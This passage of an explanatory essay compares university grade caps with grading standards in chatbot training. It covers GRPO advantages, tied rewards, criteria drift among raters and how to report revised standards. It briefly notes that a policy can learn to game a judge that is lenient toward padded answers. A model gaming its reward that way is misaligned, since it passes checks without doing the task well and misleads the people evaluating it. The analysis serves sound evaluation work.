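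*Adapting Courses and Assessments to Enable Fair Grade Differentiation*, from Harvard's Bok Center, instead advises instructors to check how much of a grade rests on effort and completion, and to include open-ended tasks that let the strongest students stand out. The early reports come from a few courses, a year before the cap takes effect, so they point to a risk but can't show the cap's effects.

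The philosopher Rinard, who voted for the cap, has designed a course that uses both kinds of standard. Written exams with fixed criteria determine whether a student gets into the A range, and very hard multiple-choice exams then separate the A's from the A−'s. Students can help each other prepare for the written exams without lowering their own chances, and a poor result on the multiple-choice exams can't push anyone out of the A range. A company could use a fixed standard to decide which answers are acceptable, then compare those answers to choose the best.

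### Comparison as a reward

Comparison is common in AI training. One widely used method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight, and the judge gives each a reward r. The algorithm then converts each reward to

A = (r − group mean)/group standard deviation.

It makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If the grader is equally lenient with every answer, A stays the same, because the mean rises by as much as each score.

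But A contains no absolute standard either. Suppose seven answers get a 4 and one gets a 5. The mean is 4.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so A is about 2.65 for the best answer and −0.38 for the others. If seven answers get a 1 and one gets a 2, the values of A are the same, so training reinforces the best of eight bad answers as strongly as the best of eight good ones.

That is useful early on, when the policy can't yet produce better answers and training still has to steer it. It is riskier if all eight answers are harmful, because training then encourages the least harmful one. The company could add a fixed minimum and not reinforce any answer below it.

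Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If seven answers score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the highest-scoring answer's A is again 2.65, even if the extra 0.01 is noise. Leniency towards only some answers, such as padded ones, doesn't cancel out, so the policy can still learn to game the judge.

### When all eight answers pass

Suppose the judge only gives a pass or a fail, and each answer independently passes with probability p. All eight answers get the same verdict with probability

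p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

In such a group, every reward equals the mean, so no answer gains or loses and the group teaches the policy nothing.

| Chance that an answer passes | Groups with eight identical verdicts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

As the pass rate rises from 50% to 95%, the company needs about three times as many groups to get the same number of useful ones. Lowering the judge's pass mark has the same effect as improving the policy. Leniency applied equally to all answers is therefore harmless only while it doesn't push scores to the top of the scale. A pass mark that is far too strict is just as wasteful, since a pass rate of 5% also makes 66% of groups uniform.

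The average pass rate can understate how many groups are uniform. If the policy always passes on half of the prompts and passes 80% of the time on the rest, its average is 90%, but 58% of groups are uniform, compared with 43% if it passed 90% of the time on every prompt.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rewards tied in GRPO training on medical and scientific questions. The judges checked each answer against several weighted criteria, so two answers could receive different rewards even if both met most of the criteria. Still, depending on the judge, the policy and the format of the verdict, between 26% and 69% of pairs of answers had identical rewards during the first 80 training steps. In between 2.6% and 38.8% of groups of eight, all the answers had the same reward.

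When the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, ties became rarer in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. Policies trained on the finer ratings did better on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of eight with the stronger judge, although many of the differences were small. The finer ratings were not consistently more accurate, so the benefit seems to have come from separating answers that would otherwise have tied.

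Fewer ties do not guarantee better training, because separating answers helps only if the judge ranks them correctly. When the weaker judge gave its verdict before its explanation, ties became more common in all four of its settings, yet the policies scored higher on all eight tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a faulty explanation first can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict.

### When people learn what they want

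The chatbot company could also deal with a crowded top category by deliberately raising the standard for an excellent answer. People who rate outputs often revise their standards anyway, because they can't foresee everything that matters before they start.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine professionals who build products with language models. The participants used a tool that suggested criteria, asked them to mark outputs as good or bad, and chose automatic checks that matched their marks. The task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets.

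Most participants changed their criteria as they worked, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted criteria they already had. One participant noticed that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others "Nike", and had to decide whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable at all. The participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

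Another change was less clearly an improvement. Two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the outputs broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most entities. They may have realised that the rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to fit what the model could do. A useful test is whether the reason for the change would still hold if the mistake were rare. The hashtag question passes this test because the original criterion did not answer it, but relaxing a rule because most outputs break it fails.

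One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. Freezing criteria too early can therefore preserve a mistake. The study was small and the sessions short, so the criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would keep coming. They compare this to courts, which keep getting cases that existing law doesn't settle. They suggest having people reassess outputs after revising their criteria, as teachers do when they change a marking scheme partway through grading.

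### Should the standard rise with the chatbot?

There are good reasons to raise the standard. If 97% of answers are rated excellent, the scale no longer helps anyone choose between two versions, and training against a pass mark that nearly every answer reaches is wasted. Users' expectations may also rise, so an answer that impressed them two years ago now seems ordinary. Better answers can also reveal faults that went unnoticed before. For example, once a chatbot stops inventing its sources, reviewers can start to ask whether it chose the best ones.

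The main drawback of moving the boundary is that the ratings no longer show whether the chatbot has improved. If the company raises the boundary by 0.5 whenever quality rises by 0.5, the share of excellent answers stays at 15.9%, and the fixed standard has become a quota. The ratings can also hide a decline if a new version is worse and reviewers lower their standard to match.

This danger is greatest at the bottom of the scale. An answer that gives a dangerous dose of a medicine is harmful no matter how good the chatbot's other answers are. The boundary for harmful answers should therefore change only when the company learns something new about harm, but the boundary for excellent answers can reasonably rise as users expect more.

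The company can avoid much of the conflict by not using one boundary for everything. Training can use comparisons, a finer scale or a pass mark that moves with the policy, because it needs to distinguish between the answers the policy writes now. Release decisions and monthly reports need a fixed standard because they compare different versions of the chatbot. This takes more resources than a single rating, but it lets the company make the training reward stricter without changing the standard used in its reports.

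### Changing the standard and keeping the record

When the company does revise a standard that it reports, it can keep the old and new results comparable:

1. Give each version of the standard a date, and keep its full wording and its example answers. Record the reason for the change before calculating how it affects the scores.
2. Draw a shared sample of saved answers from several periods, including the current one.
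3. Have the same raters judge the sample under both versions, without knowing which period an answer comes from. Half of them should start with the old version and half with the new one.
4. Publish both series for as long as the old one still separates answers.

Suppose average quality is 0 in January, 0.5 in July and 1 in December, and the company raises the top boundary from 1 to 1.5 in July.

| Share of excellent answers | January | July | December |
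|---|---|---|---|
| Old standard | 15.9% | 30.9% | 50.0% |
| New standard | 6.7% | 15.9% | 30.9% |

A company that published only its results under the standard in force at the time would report 15.9% in both January and July, as if nothing had improved. The full series under either standard shows the improvement. The company has a January figure for the new standard only because it saved its January answers and rated them again.

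The raters' own standard may have drifted since January, so the company should check that their ratings under the old version still match the trusted labels on its anchors.

A revision that adds a requirement, such as citing sources, can change the order of the answers, as can a new judge. The company should then read the answers that changed category. If most lost their 5 for lack of sources, the revision worked as intended. If many lost it for other reasons, the raters have also changed how they grade in some other way.

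Universities have taken only the first of these steps. When Princeton dropped its target, it planned to attach a letter about the old policy and its repeal to the transcripts of students who had taken courses under that policy. Harvard's proposal also included a clear line on transcripts between grades from before and after the cap, according to Harvard FAS. An employer can see from such a note that the standard changed, but not by how much. To measure the size of the change, instructors would have to grade some of the same work under both rules.
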